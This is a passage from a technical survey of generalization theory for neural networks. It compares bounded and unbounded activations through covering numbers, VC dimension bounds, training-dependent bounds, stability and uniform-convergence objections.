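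A rational function can approximate ReLU very closely on a bounded interval. A degree of about 0.61 · ln²(4t/ε) is enough to keep the error to at most ε for inputs between −t and t. With t = 100 and ε = 0.001, this degree is about 101, whereas a polynomial would need a degree of about 14,000. The rational function may be far from ReLU outside the interval, so Zhang and Kileel keep the inputs to every layer bounded. They limit the network's inputs to [−1, 1] and the sum of the absolute values of the weights and bias entering each unit to at most ω.

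An error in the first layer can grow by a factor of ω in each later layer. With ten layers and ω = 100, the first approximation needs an error of about 10⁻²¹ to contribute only 0.001 to the final output. This raises the degree from 101 to about 1,800, and the degree enters the complexity bound only through its logarithm. For width d and L layers, the result for ReLU networks is about

d · L · √( ln(dLω) / m ).

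For d = 100, L = 10 and ω = 100, and with all constants set to 1, this falls below 1 at about 11.5 million examples.

Zhang and Kileel report that, under mild conditions, the bound matches the best earlier one for ReLU networks with limited weights. They add that the method also works for tanh, which rational functions can approximate too. The bounded domain matters for ReLU because the approximation must be accurate wherever the hidden inputs can fall.

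### Learning from an endless sequence

Limited weights and clipped outputs also allow a guarantee without any assumption about how the data arise. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a learner that receives one input at a time, predicts a value and then sees the correct one. An adversary may choose the inputs, but some network in the class must fit all the correct values. The goal is to limit the total loss over an endless sequence, and there is no separate test set.

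The networks have k ReLU units and d inputs. The input vector and each hidden weight vector have length at most 1, the output weights lie between −1 and 1, and the outputs are clipped to [−1, 1]. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that some learner has a total squared loss of at most a constant times k² · log⁴ d, however long the sequence is. If d is much larger than k², then for every learner there is a sequence on which the loss is at least a constant times k² · log(d/k²). For a single ReLU unit without an output weight, some learner has a total loss of at most a fixed constant, whatever the number of inputs.

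Part of the proof shows how losses reduce the covering number. Suppose two networks fit all the earlier values but give different answers to the next input, with a squared difference of g. At every distance below g/4, measured by the squared difference, the networks that give the first answer and those that give the second need separate covers, so at least one of the two answers cuts the covering number in half or more. The total loss is therefore at most a constant times the area under log N(ε) from ε = 0 to the largest distance between two functions in the class.

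The limits on the class make this largest distance finite. Without them, the loss on the first example could be arbitrarily large, because after the learner predicts a value at x = 1, the adversary could choose c to make c · max(0, x) arbitrarily far from that prediction.

This argument alone gives a bound roughly proportional to the number of weights, about kd. To replace d with a power of log d, Doron-Arad and colleagues use the argument only for small differences and handle the large ones with a version of the fat-shattering dimension for sequences. For k = 2, ignoring constants, k² · log⁴ d is smaller than kd only above about 19,000 inputs. For deeper networks, the total loss can grow like kᴸ, where L is the depth, and a lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable under comparable limits.

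A bounded loss is not enough in this setting. If every inexact prediction has a loss of 1, no learner can guarantee a finite total loss, even for two ReLU units and one input. With squared loss, the total can be finite even if there are infinitely many errors, since errors of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on have squares that add up to ⅓. The 0-or-1 loss is bounded, but it jumps from 0 to 1 for any error, however small, so it is not Lipschitz, and any two different functions are at distance 1 from each other.

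### Normalizing inside the network

A network can also bound its hidden vectors by rescaling them. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) uses this method for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer represents each element of a sequence, such as a word, by a vector. Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from the whole sequence. The averaging weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average cannot be longer than the longest vector being averaged.

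Attention computes the weights of its average from scores, and each score is a product of two of the vectors and a weight matrix. Doubling the length of every vector therefore makes the scores four times as large. Because longer vectors make attention more sensitive to its weight matrices, limiting vector length is especially useful here.

Edelman and colleagues provide this limit by projecting every vector onto the ball of radius 1 at two points in each layer of a transformer. The projection divides any vector longer than 1 by its length and leaves the others unchanged. Like clipping, it never increases the distance between two vectors. The transformer can use ReLU because the projection bounds the vectors whatever the activation is. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues used the same projection on the hidden state of a recurrent network.

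For sequences of T elements and m examples, the logarithm of the covering number then grows only like log(mT). But this logarithm still contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth unless all spectral norms are at most 1 and the activation has Lipschitz constant 1. Like tanh, the projection limits the size of the vector entering each layer, but it doesn't limit how much later layers can amplify a change in that vector. Edelman and colleagues note that the dependence on the spectral norms would be worse without the projection.

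The projection also removes positive homogeneity, because a vector of length 1 and its double project to the same point. Proofs based on the path norm use this property to move weights from one layer to another, which is no longer possible across the projection.

Standard layer normalization instead subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and then rescales every vector, however short, to a fixed length. This can greatly increase small distances. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart, but dividing each by its length gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. The projection would leave both original vectors unchanged. Since the original vectors can be arbitrarily close to zero, division by the length has no Lipschitz constant, and a cover of the vectors before the division doesn't give a cover afterwards.

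Division also makes a limit on the norm of the preceding weight matrix meaningless. If a layer computes Wx and divides the result by its length, multiplying W by 1,000 doesn't change the output. Networks where W has a spectral norm of at most 0.001 therefore compute the same functions as those where the norm is at most 1,000, so no valid bound can shrink with the norm of W. With the projection, limiting W to a smaller norm does produce a smaller class of functions.

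In practice, programs add a small constant to the variance of the coordinates before dividing by its square root, which restores a Lipschitz constant, but a large one. With the common value 0.00001, a single normalization can increase distances by a factor of up to 316, and the upper bound for ten in a row is 10²⁵. A covering bound that counts parameters could tolerate this factor because it would appear only inside a logarithm, but a norm-based bound that multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the layers would be useless.

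## Is a bounded activation ever the harder case?

A bounded activation can be the harder case when capacity is measured by VC dimension. The best known upper bounds are much larger for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks, and some bounded activations give even tiny networks an infinite VC dimension. The proofs so far limit the weights, clip the outputs or measure how far the outputs move, but when a network classifies by the sign of its output, the output's scale doesn't affect the VC dimension. Bounding the hidden values also helps little if the weights are unlimited, because the next layer can scale those values up again.

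### Counting regions of weight space

To bound the VC dimension of a ReLU network, we fix m inputs and treat the P weights and biases as the variables. The network shatters the inputs only if varying these parameters produces all 2ᵐ possible labellings, so it is enough to show that they produce fewer than 2ᵐ.

Take the network

f(x) = w₃ · max(0, w₁x) + w₄ · max(0, w₂x)

and the input x = 1. The signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the space of weights into four regions. The output is 0 in one region and w₁w₃, w₂w₄ or w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ in the others. Each of these is a polynomial in the weights.

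The same happens in larger networks, one layer at a time. In the first layer, every weighted input is a linear function of the weights, and its sign decides whether the unit is on or off. These signs, taken over all m inputs, divide the weight space into regions. Within each region, the weighted inputs of the second layer are polynomials in the weights of degree at most 2. Their signs split the region further, and in layer i the degree is at most i. In each of the final regions, the network's output on each of the m inputs is a single polynomial in the weights.

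A theorem by Hugh Warren limits the number of sign patterns that polynomials can produce. N polynomials of degree at most D in P variables, with P no larger than N, have at most

2 · (2eND/P)ᴾ

patterns. For fixed P and D, this grows only like Nᴾ, while the number of conceivable patterns is 2ᴺ.

For the network with four weights, multiplying the counts for the two layers gives at most about 6,455 · m⁶ labellings of m inputs. For m ≥ 46, this is less than 2ᵐ, so the VC dimension is at most 45. The true value is 2, because all positive inputs get the same label and so do all negative ones. The count is therefore loose for small networks, but it still shows how the VC dimension grows.

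### How many points can a ReLU network label?

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, used this argument to prove that a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times

P · L · log P.

They also constructed ReLU networks whose VC dimension is at least a smaller constant times P · L · log(P/L). The two bounds have the same order unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of parameters.

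The construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. Each input specifies one of n weights and one of b digits. The first layer selects the weight, the following layers read its digits, and the last two layers select the specified digit. Since we can choose the digits freely, the network can label the nb inputs in every possible way. Earlier constructions read one digit at a time. The construction by Bartlett and colleagues reads several at once, which adds the logarithmic factor.

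With n = 10,000 weights of b = 30 digits each, a network that reads three digits at a time has 53 layers, 472 units and 11,322 parameters. It shatters 300,000 points, or about 26 per parameter. The upper bound is about 12 million, 40 times as large. A network of the same depth and size that reads one digit at a time would shatter only 110,000 points. Unlimited weights matter here because separating numbers that differ only in the thirtieth digit takes weights of about 4 billion.

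Neither bound depends on the range of the activation. Bartlett and colleagues extend them to every piecewise linear activation with a fixed number of pieces, including clipped ReLU.

Networks of step units, which are also bounded, have a smaller VC dimension. A step unit passes on only 0 or 1, so the degree of the polynomials does not build up from layer to layer, and the upper bound is about P · log P at any depth. Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, proved a lower bound of the same order, disproving a popular conjecture that the dimension grows only in proportion to P. If we replace every ReLU in the 53-layer network with a step function, the network can shatter at most about 179,000 points, fewer than the 300,000 it shatters with ReLU. The smaller dimension comes from the flat pieces of the step function rather than from its bounded range, as clipped ReLU shows.

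Even the smaller bounds give no useful guarantee for many deep networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a VC bound needs at least about as many examples as parameters to be informative, and these networks have fewer.

### Why the sigmoid resists this count

For a fixed input x, the output of a sigmoid unit is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷˣ), which is not a polynomial in w on any interval. Warren's count of sign patterns requires polynomials, so it does not apply however finely we divide the space of weights.

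Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag first proved that sigmoid networks have a finite VC dimension, using a result from mathematical logic. Karpinski and Macintyre then gave the first bound polynomial in the size of the network, in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*.

Their proof uses, for each input, the surface in the space of weights where the network's output is exactly 0. The label of that input can change only when the weights cross this surface. The number of labellings is therefore at most the number of cells that the surfaces cut out, apart from technicalities about weights that lie on a surface. Another result of Warren's bounds the number of cells if we know how many separate pieces the surfaces can have where they intersect.

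For polynomials, the degree limits the number of pieces. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D zeros, unless it is zero everywhere. A theorem by Askold Khovanskii does the same job for expressions with exponentials. Its simplest case is that a sum of q terms of the form c · eᵃˣ, with different values of a, has at most q − 1 zeros. In several variables, however, the bound contains the factor

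2^(q(q−1)/2),

where q is the number of exponentials.

This factor makes the result large. An intersection can involve up to P surfaces, each for a different input, and every unit contributes an exponential for every input. With U units, q is therefore about PU. The VC bound is about twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces, and so about (PU)². Anthony and Bartlett give the explicit form

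VC dimension ≤ (PU)² + 11PU · log₂(18PU²).

For ReLU, Bartlett and colleagues prove a bound proportional to PU, without the square, and show that this is the best possible order. Replacing the ReLUs in the 53-layer network with sigmoids raises the upper bound from 12 million to about 29 trillion.

The difficulty comes from the sigmoid's exponential, not its bounded range. The method of Karpinski and Macintyre covers Pfaffian activations, whose derivatives are polynomials in the function itself or in simpler functions of the same kind. The sigmoid is Pfaffian because its derivative is σ − σ². Softplus is unbounded, but it is also Pfaffian because its derivative is the sigmoid, and the method gives it a bound of the same order as the sigmoid's.

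Some bounded activations resemble the sigmoid but are much easier to analyze. Softsign, which divides z by 1 + |z|, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a computer can evaluate it with a comparison and basic arithmetic. Anthony and Bartlett show that a class of functions with P parameters has a VC dimension of at most 4P(t + 2) if a program can compute the functions' labels in t such steps. For a softsign network, t is roughly proportional to P, so the bound grows roughly as P². *Erzeugunsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with rational activation function* (2025) finds that, for classifiers built from polynomials, the VC dimension is close to the dimension of the parameter space, up to logarithmic terms.

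Even the sigmoid becomes easy with one hidden layer and whole-number inputs. Since e⁻ʷˣ equals (e⁻ʷ)ˣ, we can use v = e⁻ʷ as the variable instead of w. The exponential is then a power of v, and the unit's output is one polynomial divided by another. For inputs between −D and D and n inputs per unit, Anthony and Bartlett obtain a VC dimension of at most

2P · log₂(60nD).

A network with 100 input pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255, and 100 hidden units has 10,201 parameters. This bound is about 419,000 for that network, while the general formula for sigmoid networks gives about a trillion.

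### The gap between the sigmoid bounds

Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, proved that some sigmoid networks have a VC dimension of at least a constant times P². They first built networks from step and linear units, again storing labels in the digits of weights. A sigmoid unit can approximate either kind. It acts almost like a step function when its incoming weights are very large. Very small incoming weights keep it on the nearly straight part of its curve, and large outgoing weights can then restore the scale. With no limit on the weights, both approximations can be as accurate as necessary on any finite set of inputs.

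In a version by Anthony and Bartlett, a sigmoid network with 52 layers, 77 units and 11,322 parameters shatters 287,794 points. The upper bound on the number of points this network can shatter is about 760 billion, more than two million times as large. If the number of units grows in proportion to the number of parameters, P, the lower bound grows like P² and the upper bound like P⁴.

The table gives the order of the largest VC dimension possible for a network with P parameters, L layers and U units. Entries containing L assume that L is well below P, and the P² lower bounds require depth to grow with P.

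| Activation | Bounded range | Largest VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | Yes | P · log P |
| Clipped ReLU | Yes | P · L · log P |
| ReLU | No | P · L · log P |
| Softsign | Yes | P² |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Yes | Between P² and (PU)² |
| Softplus | No | Between P² and (PU)² |

Karpinski and Macintyre suspected that Khovanskii's factor could be reduced to about q^q, which would lower the upper bound to about PU · log(PU), close to the one for ReLU. But the general bound has not improved since. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) and *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) both still cite (PU)². The 2026 paper proves a bound of about U · log U for a special case with one hidden layer, where the inputs are 0 or 1 and only the biases can vary.

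It is therefore unclear whether sigmoid networks have a larger VC dimension than ReLU networks. If L can be as large as a fixed fraction of P, the largest VC dimension for ReLU grows like P², as does the lower bound for the sigmoid. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) describes the difference in the upper bounds as a likely result of current limits in mathematics.

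There is some evidence that sigmoids are more powerful than ReLUs in other ways. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* uses about √(n · log n) sigmoid units to decide whether two n-bit strings share a 1 in an odd number of positions. ReLU networks need at least about n/log n units for the same task. This result concerns a single function and does not show that sigmoid networks can shatter more points.

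### A bounded activation with infinite VC dimension

Other bounded activations are certainly worse than ReLU. Sontag found the first smooth, increasing one that gives a small network an infinite VC dimension. Anthony and Bartlett present a simpler example,

s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + c · z³ · exp(−z²) · sin z,

where c is a small positive constant. The function increases from 0 to 1. With c = 0.05, it never differs from the sigmoid by more than 0.02.

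Two hidden units are enough to isolate the added term. The sigmoid's values at z and −z add up to 1, and the added term has the same value at both points, so

s(ax) + s(−ax) − 1 = 2c · (ax)³ · exp(−a²x²) · sin(ax).

For positive a and x, every factor except the sine is positive, so the network classifies x as "yes" exactly when sin(ax) is positive. The single weight a therefore determines how every x is classified.

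A single weight a can produce every labelling of the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, for any number of points, if the sign of sin(ax) gives the label. For example, to label the inputs 1, 2 and 4 "yes", "no" and "yes", we write the labels as the digits 0, 1 and 0, append a 1, and read the result as the binary fraction 0.0101, which is 5/16. We then set a = 2π · 5/16, so that the angle at x = 1 is 5/16 of a full turn. Each doubling of x shifts the binary digits one place to the left. Digits in front of the point are full turns and do not affect the sine. If the first digit after the point is 0, the angle is in the first half of a turn and the sine is positive; if it is 1, the angle is in the second half and the sine is negative. The final 1 keeps the angle away from the boundaries between the halves, where the sine is zero. The sines for the three inputs are 0.92, −0.71 and 1, which match the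 labels. More points require more digits, but the method is the same.

The oscillation continues forever, although its height shrinks extremely fast. The sine crosses zero infinitely often, whereas polynomials and sums of real exponentials can do so only a limited number of times. Changing a rescales the input, which lets the network place these crossings almost at will.

This can also happen with an unbounded activation. The function z + sin z is smooth, increasing and unbounded. If the output unit can also read the input directly, it can subtract ax from the hidden unit's output, which leaves sin(ax) and gives an infinite VC dimension.

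### What a margin changes

The oscillating network's outputs have the correct signs but are very small. With c = 0.05, the outputs at 1, 2 and 4 are about 0.015, −0.0000009 and 8 · 10⁻²⁶. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computer that adds the two hidden values and subtracts 1 would lose the third output.

Whatever the value of a, the network's output never falls below about −0.000011 for positive inputs, so it cannot classify them as "no" with a larger margin than this. A margin of ½ would require output weights about 47,000 times as large. For the three points with the value of a above, the factor would be about 6 · 10²⁴.

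Limiting the output weights removes the problem. The function s is bounded and Lipschitz, so Bartlett's theorem for one hidden layer gives a finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin, however large a is. The function also meets Daniely and Granot's condition on derivatives, so their bound for networks with limited norms applies to it.

A network can have an infinite VC dimension and still have a finite fat-shattering dimension at every positive margin, because the VC dimension requires only that the margin be above zero. When the network shatters a finite set of points, one of its outputs has the smallest margin, and the set counts towards the fat-shattering dimension at every margin below that. The fat-shattering dimension therefore grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

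By contrast, ReLU networks with a fixed number of units and unlimited hidden weights have finite VC dimension, but by the earlier scaling argument, limiting their output weights does not reduce their fat-shattering dimension.

Anthony and Bartlett consider it unnatural that an arbitrarily small change to the activation should affect how a network behaves in practice. They also show that replacing any increasing activation between 0 and 1 with a staircase of about 1/Δ steps changes it by at most Δ at any point and gives the network a finite VC dimension, even if it was infinite before. With Δ = 0.001, about a thousand steps are enough to replace the oscillating function, and the VC bound depends on the number of steps only through its logarithm.

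## Do analyses of the training process avoid the difficulty?

Most of the bounds discussed so far cover every network within some limit on its size or weights, including networks that no training run would produce. An analysis of training needs to cover only the networks that training can reach. If those networks have small weights, a proof for ReLU can work without a bounded activation. This approach succeeds in several settings, but many analyses of training require a smooth activation, and ReLU is not smooth at zero.

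### Does a good fit keep the weights small?

Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021) prove in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that a small training error is enough to keep the output weights small in a network with one hidden layer of any width and no negative output weights. This holds for any training method.

If the average squared error on the training data is at most δ² and the labels have average absolute value M, then with high probability the output weights add up to no more than the limit in the table. The last column gives this limit for δ = 0.1, M = 1 and inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates.

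| Activation | Limit on the sum of output weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 3(1 + e)(δ + 2M) | 23.4 |
| ReLU | 4(δ + 2M)/μ | 21.1 |
| Step function | 2(δ + 2M)/η | 14.0 |

Here μ is the smallest average output of a ReLU unit whose weight vector has length 1. In the example, μ is about 0.40. For the step function, every weighted input w·x with ‖w‖ = 1 must be at least η with probability at least η. The example satisfies this condition with η = 0.3.

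The proof for the sigmoid relies on all the output weights and hidden values being non-negative, so the units' contributions to the output cannot cancel. On at least a third of the training inputs, each unit's weighted input is −1 or more, so its output is at least 0.27. The network's average output is therefore at least 0.09 times the sum of the output weights. But a network that fits the labels has an average output of at most δ + 2M, which limits the sum. A cover of the possible hidden weight vectors extends the argument to all units at once.

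The theorems assume that inputs with d coordinates are almost never longer than a constant times √d, and that the number of examples is not exponential in d. The sigmoid result also requires the weighted inputs to be distributed symmetrically around zero and the hidden weights to be bounded, though the bound may be extremely large. The ReLU result needs no bound on the hidden weights, because positive homogeneity lets one rescale every hidden weight vector to length 1, but it does require that very large weighted inputs be rare. For ReLU and the step function, about d · ln d examples are enough to control the output weights.

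The condition on the signs is necessary. If two units have the same incoming weights but output weights of 1,000 and −1,000, their contributions to the output cancel, yet they add 2,000 to the sum of absolute output weights.

ReLU's unbounded range therefore does not prevent bounding the norms here. It becomes a problem only when Gamarnik and colleagues turn the limit on the output weights into a generalization bound, because they use Bartlett's theorem for one hidden layer, which requires bounded units. They replace ReLU with clipped ReLU and shrink the hidden weights until the weighted inputs rarely exceed 1. Shrinking the hidden weights multiplies the output weights by about √d, and the sample size depends on a high power of the output weights' sum. For a fixed accuracy, the resulting sample size is about d⁶ · ln³ d for ReLU, compared with d · ln² d for the step function and for sigmoids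 with moderate hidden weights. With 100 inputs (d = 100) and all constants set to 1, these formulas give about 10¹⁴ and 2,100 examples.

The sixth power probably comes from the proof. If the hidden weight vectors have length 1, the sum of the output weights is also a path norm. The peeling argument then needs only a number of examples proportional to d when predictions are clipped to the range of the labels.

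### Measuring from the starting point

Ordinary networks have output weights of both signs, so a good fit does not guarantee small norms. However, gradient-based training starts from random weights and often ends close to them. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie measure how far training has moved the network by

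κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖,

where vⱼ is the output weight of hidden unit j, wⱼ holds its incoming weights after training and wⱼ⁰ holds their initial values. With wⱼ⁰ = 0, this is the standard path norm.

In a network with 10,000 hidden units and output weights of 0.01, κ is 0.01 if training moves one hidden weight vector by a distance of 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The product of the Frobenius norm of the output weights and the Frobenius distance moved by the hidden weights is 1. If training instead moves every hidden weight vector by 0.01, both κ and the product are 1. For networks with one output, κ is never larger than the product.

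For inputs of length 1 and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most about

( ‖v‖ · S + κ · √(ln d) ) / √m,

apart from constants and smaller logarithms. In this formula, m is the number of examples, d is the width, and S is the typical length of the hidden vector before training.

The theorem covers every Lipschitz activation, including ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. ReLU's positive homogeneity would not help here, because the distance ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ does not factor out of the difference between a unit's outputs before and after training. Lei and Xie divide this difference by the distance and group the units by how far they have moved, with each group's upper limit twice the previous one. There are only logarithmically many groups, so combining them loosens the bound only slightly.

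The proof does not use a bounded range, and the sigmoid can give a worse bound than ReLU. The sigmoid's outputs start near ½, so with 262,144 hidden units S is about 256. For 13,007 examples and an output weight vector of length 1, the first term of the bound alone is about 2.2. Subtracting ½ from the sigmoid removes most of this term.

Those two sizes come from the experiments. Lei and Xie trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 images and widths from 64 to 262,144. They also trained networks to tell airplanes from automobiles on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They computed their bound and eight others with all constants included, except the smoothness constant in one bound that does not apply to ReLU. Only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting, although the widest network had more than 200 million weights.

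This improves on the vacuous bounds above, but random guessing already has an error rate of 50% in a two-class task. The experiments also didn't include deep networks or bounded activations.

### Gradient descent on ReLU classifiers

Lei and Xie measured the distance after training. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues prove in advance that it stays small for very wide ReLU networks. They assume that there is a direction in weight space in which, as the weights start to move from their initial values, the score for the correct class rises by at least γ per unit of distance on every training example. Moving a distance of about 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, is then enough to make the training loss small, and gradient descent stays within about this distance.

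For L hidden layers and inputs of length 1, the expected logistic loss, averaged over the training steps, is at most about

L⁶/(mγ²),

again apart from logarithms. Doubling the number of examples therefore halves the bound, whereas most bounds based on Rademacher complexity shrink only like 1/√m. The faster rate is possible because the logistic loss is smooth and the training loss is close to zero. The activation need not be smooth.

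The scale of the random initial weights controls the size of the hidden vectors, as a bounded activation function would. ReLU halves the average squared weighted input, and multiplying each hidden vector by √(2/d), where d is the width, compensates for this. The hidden vectors therefore start with length about 1 in every layer, and training changes them only slightly.

The usual layer-by-layer estimate of this change grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues instead obtain a factor of about L² by bounding the change on a finite set of inputs that covers the sphere, then extending the bound to the inputs in between. The size of this set is exponential in the depth, but only its logarithm affects the required width.

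Even so, with 1,000 examples, 100 inputs, three hidden layers and γ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 4 × 10²⁶ units per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier result by Taheri and colleagues for deep networks with smooth activations had the same dependence on m and γ, but both its bound and its required width grew exponentially with depth. In 2026, Lei and colleagues proved a bound of about 1/(mγ²) for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and the width it requires does not grow with a power of m.

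Li and colleagues tested the predicted rate on networks with one hidden layer of 128 units. The label depended on two of the d input coordinates, and the theory predicts an error proportional to d²/m for this task. The measured test error was about 0.15 · d²/m, which agrees with the prediction, but the networks were far narrower than the theorem requires. The required width includes a factor of 1/γ⁸, which alone is about 1.7 million for d = 6 if γ is 1/d.

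### Replacing one training example

Bounds based on algorithmic stability don't use covers. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained network's predictions. Suppose such a replacement changes the loss on any example by at most β. Then the network's loss on a training example is within β of the loss that a network trained without that example would have on it. The generalization gap is therefore at most β on average.

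One way to prove that gradient descent is stable is to compare runs on two training sets that differ in one example and track the distance between their weights at each step. If the gradient is Lipschitz, nearby weights have nearby gradients, so each step increases the distance by a limited factor. This argument fails for ReLU because its slope jumps at zero.

The two runs can move far apart even with a single unit max(0, w), target output 1, squared loss and step size 0.1. If they have reached w = 0.001 and w = −0.001, the next step moves the first weight to about 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the distance between them grows about a hundredfold. The first weight will approach 1, while the second will never move on this example. Clipped ReLU behaves the same way, so a bounded range does not help. With softplus, which is smooth but unbounded, the same step slightly reduces the distance.

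Similar conditions appear in other analyses of training. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent and requires an activation with a continuous derivative, which allows tanh and shifted softplus but neither version of ReLU. *Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies Rademacher complexity to the updates an optimizer can make, instead of the functions a network can compute, to measure how far the gradient from a small batch can stray from the true gradient along these updates. To guarantee that an update reduces the expected loss, the paper also assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights.

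*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) avoids the jump by not following the steps of training. It studies the ReLU network that fits every label exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights, an idealization of long training with weight decay. It compares networks by their outputs instead of their weights, because two ReLU networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

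Their main theorem gives conditions under which this network is stable:

- Some network of the same width fits the data with a Frobenius norm of at most B in every layer, and the trained network has at least as many layers.
- In the trained network, some layer k has almost rank one, so it depends mainly on one component of the vector that enters it.
- This component is itself stable when one training example changes.

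If layer k has exactly rank one, all later layers depend on a single number. By positive homogeneity, they can only multiply this number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. To produce the labels 1 and −1 from a number close to zero, they would need large weights, which the network with the smallest norm does not have. A small change in the number therefore has a limited effect on the output.

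The limit can still be large. For a network with L layers in which layer k has rank one, it is proportional to B raised to the power 2L − k + 1. With B = 2, ten layers and k = 3, this factor is about 262,000. El Harzli and colleagues also construct a case without a low-rank layer in which the early part of the network is stable, but replacing one example changes the final output by more than a fixed amount. The theorem assumes that the early part is stable, so it explains how deep ReLU networks can preserve stability but not why the early part has it.

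### Noisy training of very wide networks

Bounded activations remain a common assumption in analyses of mean-field Langevin dynamics, which describe a very wide hidden layer as a probability distribution over units and add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay. The speed of convergence depends on a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that the noise does not leave the weights stuck in one region for too long. The quadratic penalty from weight decay gives this inequality by itself, but the training loss adds a perturbation proportional to a unit's output. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) uses a lemma by Holley and Stroock, which preserves the inequality if the perturbation never exceeds some B in absolute value. The constant in the inequality then shrinks by a factor of at most e⁴ᴮ, which is about 55 for B = 1 and 485 million for B = 5. ReLU has no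 finite B, so the lemma does not apply. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) therefore excludes the plain network with one hidden layer, *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2023) gives tanh as an activation that meets its conditions, and *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) allows ReLU networks only after smooth clipping. Other proofs do not require a bounded range. *Uniform-in-$N$ log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) requires a bounded gradient instead and covers certain ReLU networks. This is plausible because a perturbation with a bounded gradient grows at most linearly, while the penalty grows quadratically. *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (2026) allows unbounded activations by proving that the weights never leave a bounded set, but it excludes ReLU because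 of its kink.

### Can a uniform bound explain generalization?

A more basic objection applies to every bound that must hold for a whole class of networks at once, even if the class contains only networks that training produces. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained deep ReLU networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using one example per step. They stopped training each network when it classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

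As the number m of training examples increased, the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. The test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a related bound grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, training on 16 times as many examples cuts the test error to about 30% of its previous value but makes the bounds more than six times as large. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with m.

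Nagarajan and Kolter then show that in some cases no uniform bound can work. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few useful coordinates and D coordinates of noise. After one step of training, the useful coordinates contribute 4 to the score for the correct label of any example. The noise in a new example contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32 · √(m/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times m, so the classifier is almost always right on new data.

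On a training example, however, the classifier has also learned that example's noise, which adds about 32 to the score. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original one. A uniform bound must hold for nearly all training sets, each paired with every classifier that any of those sets produces, so it must cover this classifier paired with the reversed set. The classifier's expected error is close to 0 but its error on the reversed set is 100%, so the bound cannot be much below 1.

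Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to separate points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell like 1/√m, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of them. The linear example has no activation, so bounding the hidden units would not solve the problem.

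Nagarajan and Kolter state some of the objection's limits themselves. Their theorem concerns bounds on the absolute gap, so a one-sided bound could still work, although they know of no simple way to prove one with existing tools. They also leave open whether uniform bounds work for networks trained with weight decay.

In the linear example, the useful signal also weakens as m grows. For a weight vector of length 1, the margin γ shrinks like 1/√m, so 1/(mγ²) stays roughly constant. The result of Li and colleagues, which relies on a uniform bound, is useful when γ does not shrink this way.

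The objection also does not contradict the theorem that learning is possible only if the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin. In that theorem, learning means succeeding on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

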